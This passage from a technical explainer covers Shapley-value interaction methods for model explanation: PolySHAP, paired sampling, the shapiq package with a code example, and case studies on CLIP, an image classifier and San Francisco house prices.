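Modelling interactions can help even if we only want one score per feature. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interactions to KernelSHAP's regression, then converts the result into Shapley values by splitting each interaction equally among its members. In the running example, the order-2 fit gives 8 to A, 12 to the pair AB and 6 to the pair AC. A's Shapley value is therefore 8 + 12/2 + 6/2 = 17.

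PolySHAP gives the exact Shapley values if we evaluate every coalition, no matter which interactions we include. When we evaluate only a sample of coalitions, KernelSHAP's linear fit treats interactions as noise. PolySHAP can account for some of them, and its estimates were more accurate in tests on several datasets.

PolySHAP's extra terms make the regression larger. With 30 features, KernelSHAP has 30 coefficients, while PolySHAP with all pairs has 465 and needs more than 465 sampled coalitions. The arithmetic in the main part of the calculation grows with the square of the number of coefficients, so PolySHAP needs about 240 times as much for that part on the same sample.

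We can get the benefit of including pairs without this drawback. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that if we sample each coalition together with its complement, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs. Covert and Lee had already found that this kind of sampling works well, but the reason was unclear.

For example, suppose A and B produce p points together but none alone, and we subtract the worth of a coalition's complement from the worth of the coalition. The result is p if the coalition contains both features, 0 if it contains one and −p if it contains neither. The results would be the same if A and B each produced p/2 separately. The paired sample therefore makes the interaction look like two individual effects, which a straight-line fit can capture exactly.

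This doesn't work for an interaction among three features. If a coalition contains two of them, neither it nor its complement gets the points, so the difference is 0, whereas three separate effects of p/3 would give a difference of p/3. To improve on KernelSHAP with paired sampling, PolySHAP therefore has to include some interactions among three or more features.

### The shapiq package

shapiq is an open-source Python package that brings many of these methods together. It can calculate SII, k-SII, STI, FSI and Banzhaf interactions, either exactly or from a sample. Thies and colleagues used its versions of permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX in their comparisons.

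The package also includes benchmark games with the model outputs already calculated. Some are based on film reviews with 14 tokens, and others on photographs divided into 14 regions or 16 patches. Researchers can test a new estimator against the exact scores without running the original models.

For a trained model and a table of data X, a basic explanation takes only a few lines:

```python
import shapiq

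explainer = shapiq.TabularExplainer(
    model=model,
    data=X,
    index="k-SII",
    max_order=2,
)
scores = explainer.explain(X[0], budget=1000)
```

This explains the first row's prediction using single features and pairs. The table supplies values for absent features, and the budget limits how many coalitions are evaluated.

### Explaining images, captions and house prices

Thies and colleagues used ProxySHAP to explain CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. The players are image patches and pieces of text, so interactions can show which words the model connects with which parts of the image. The researchers tested 200 images and captions with the existing method FIxLIP, which uses a Banzhaf version of FSI.

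Explanation quality was measured by adding or removing players in order of importance and observing how much CLIP's score changed. For the same computing time, ProxySHAP gave better results than both FIxLIP's original regression and ProxySPEX. Adding the residual correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

CLIP processes images and text separately, so once it has processed a set of partial images and a set of partial captions, comparing every image with every caption takes little extra computation. For one version of CLIP, 1,000 model calls provided about 279,000 coalition worths.

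In the Labrador photograph that Kolpaczki and colleagues used to test SVARM-IQ, all 16 patches had positive individual scores, but the interactions were more informative. Patches showing different parts of a face, such as eyes and a mouth, had positive interactions. Patches that both showed eyes had negative ones, apparently because a second pair of eyes adds less evidence for a Labrador once the first is visible.

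Fumagalli and colleagues explained a model's prediction of about $454,000 for a home in San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both had positive Shapley values. In the order-2 k-SII scores, latitude's individual score almost disappeared, and the interaction between latitude and longitude was strongly positive. This makes sense because neither coordinate identifies San Francisco without the other. Latitude's individual score is low because half the sum of its interactions is about as large as its Shapley value. Latitude may still have an effect when it is the only feature present.

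### Too many scores to read

Thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so an explanation up to order 3 has 4,525 scores, including one for each feature. With 1,776 features, the pairs alone number more than 1.5 million. Fumagalli and colleagues draw features as points and interactions as lines between them, but they acknowledge that people will need other ways to make so many scores manageable.

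Showing only the ten largest scores can be badly misleading. In the earlier example where 12 points need all ten features, k-SII at order 2 gives each feature −4.8 and each of the 45 pairs about 1.33. The ten largest scores in absolute value are therefore the individual ones, and a reader would see ten negative scores for an output of +12. Also showing the total of the hidden scores, which is +60 here, would at least let the reader see that something important is missing.

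Even if none of the 435 pairs interacted, sampling error would make about 22 appear to do so if we gave each pair a separate 95% confidence interval. For triples, there would be about 203 false positives. The largest estimated interactions are also more likely to be overestimates, so it is worth checking them with new samples before interpreting them.
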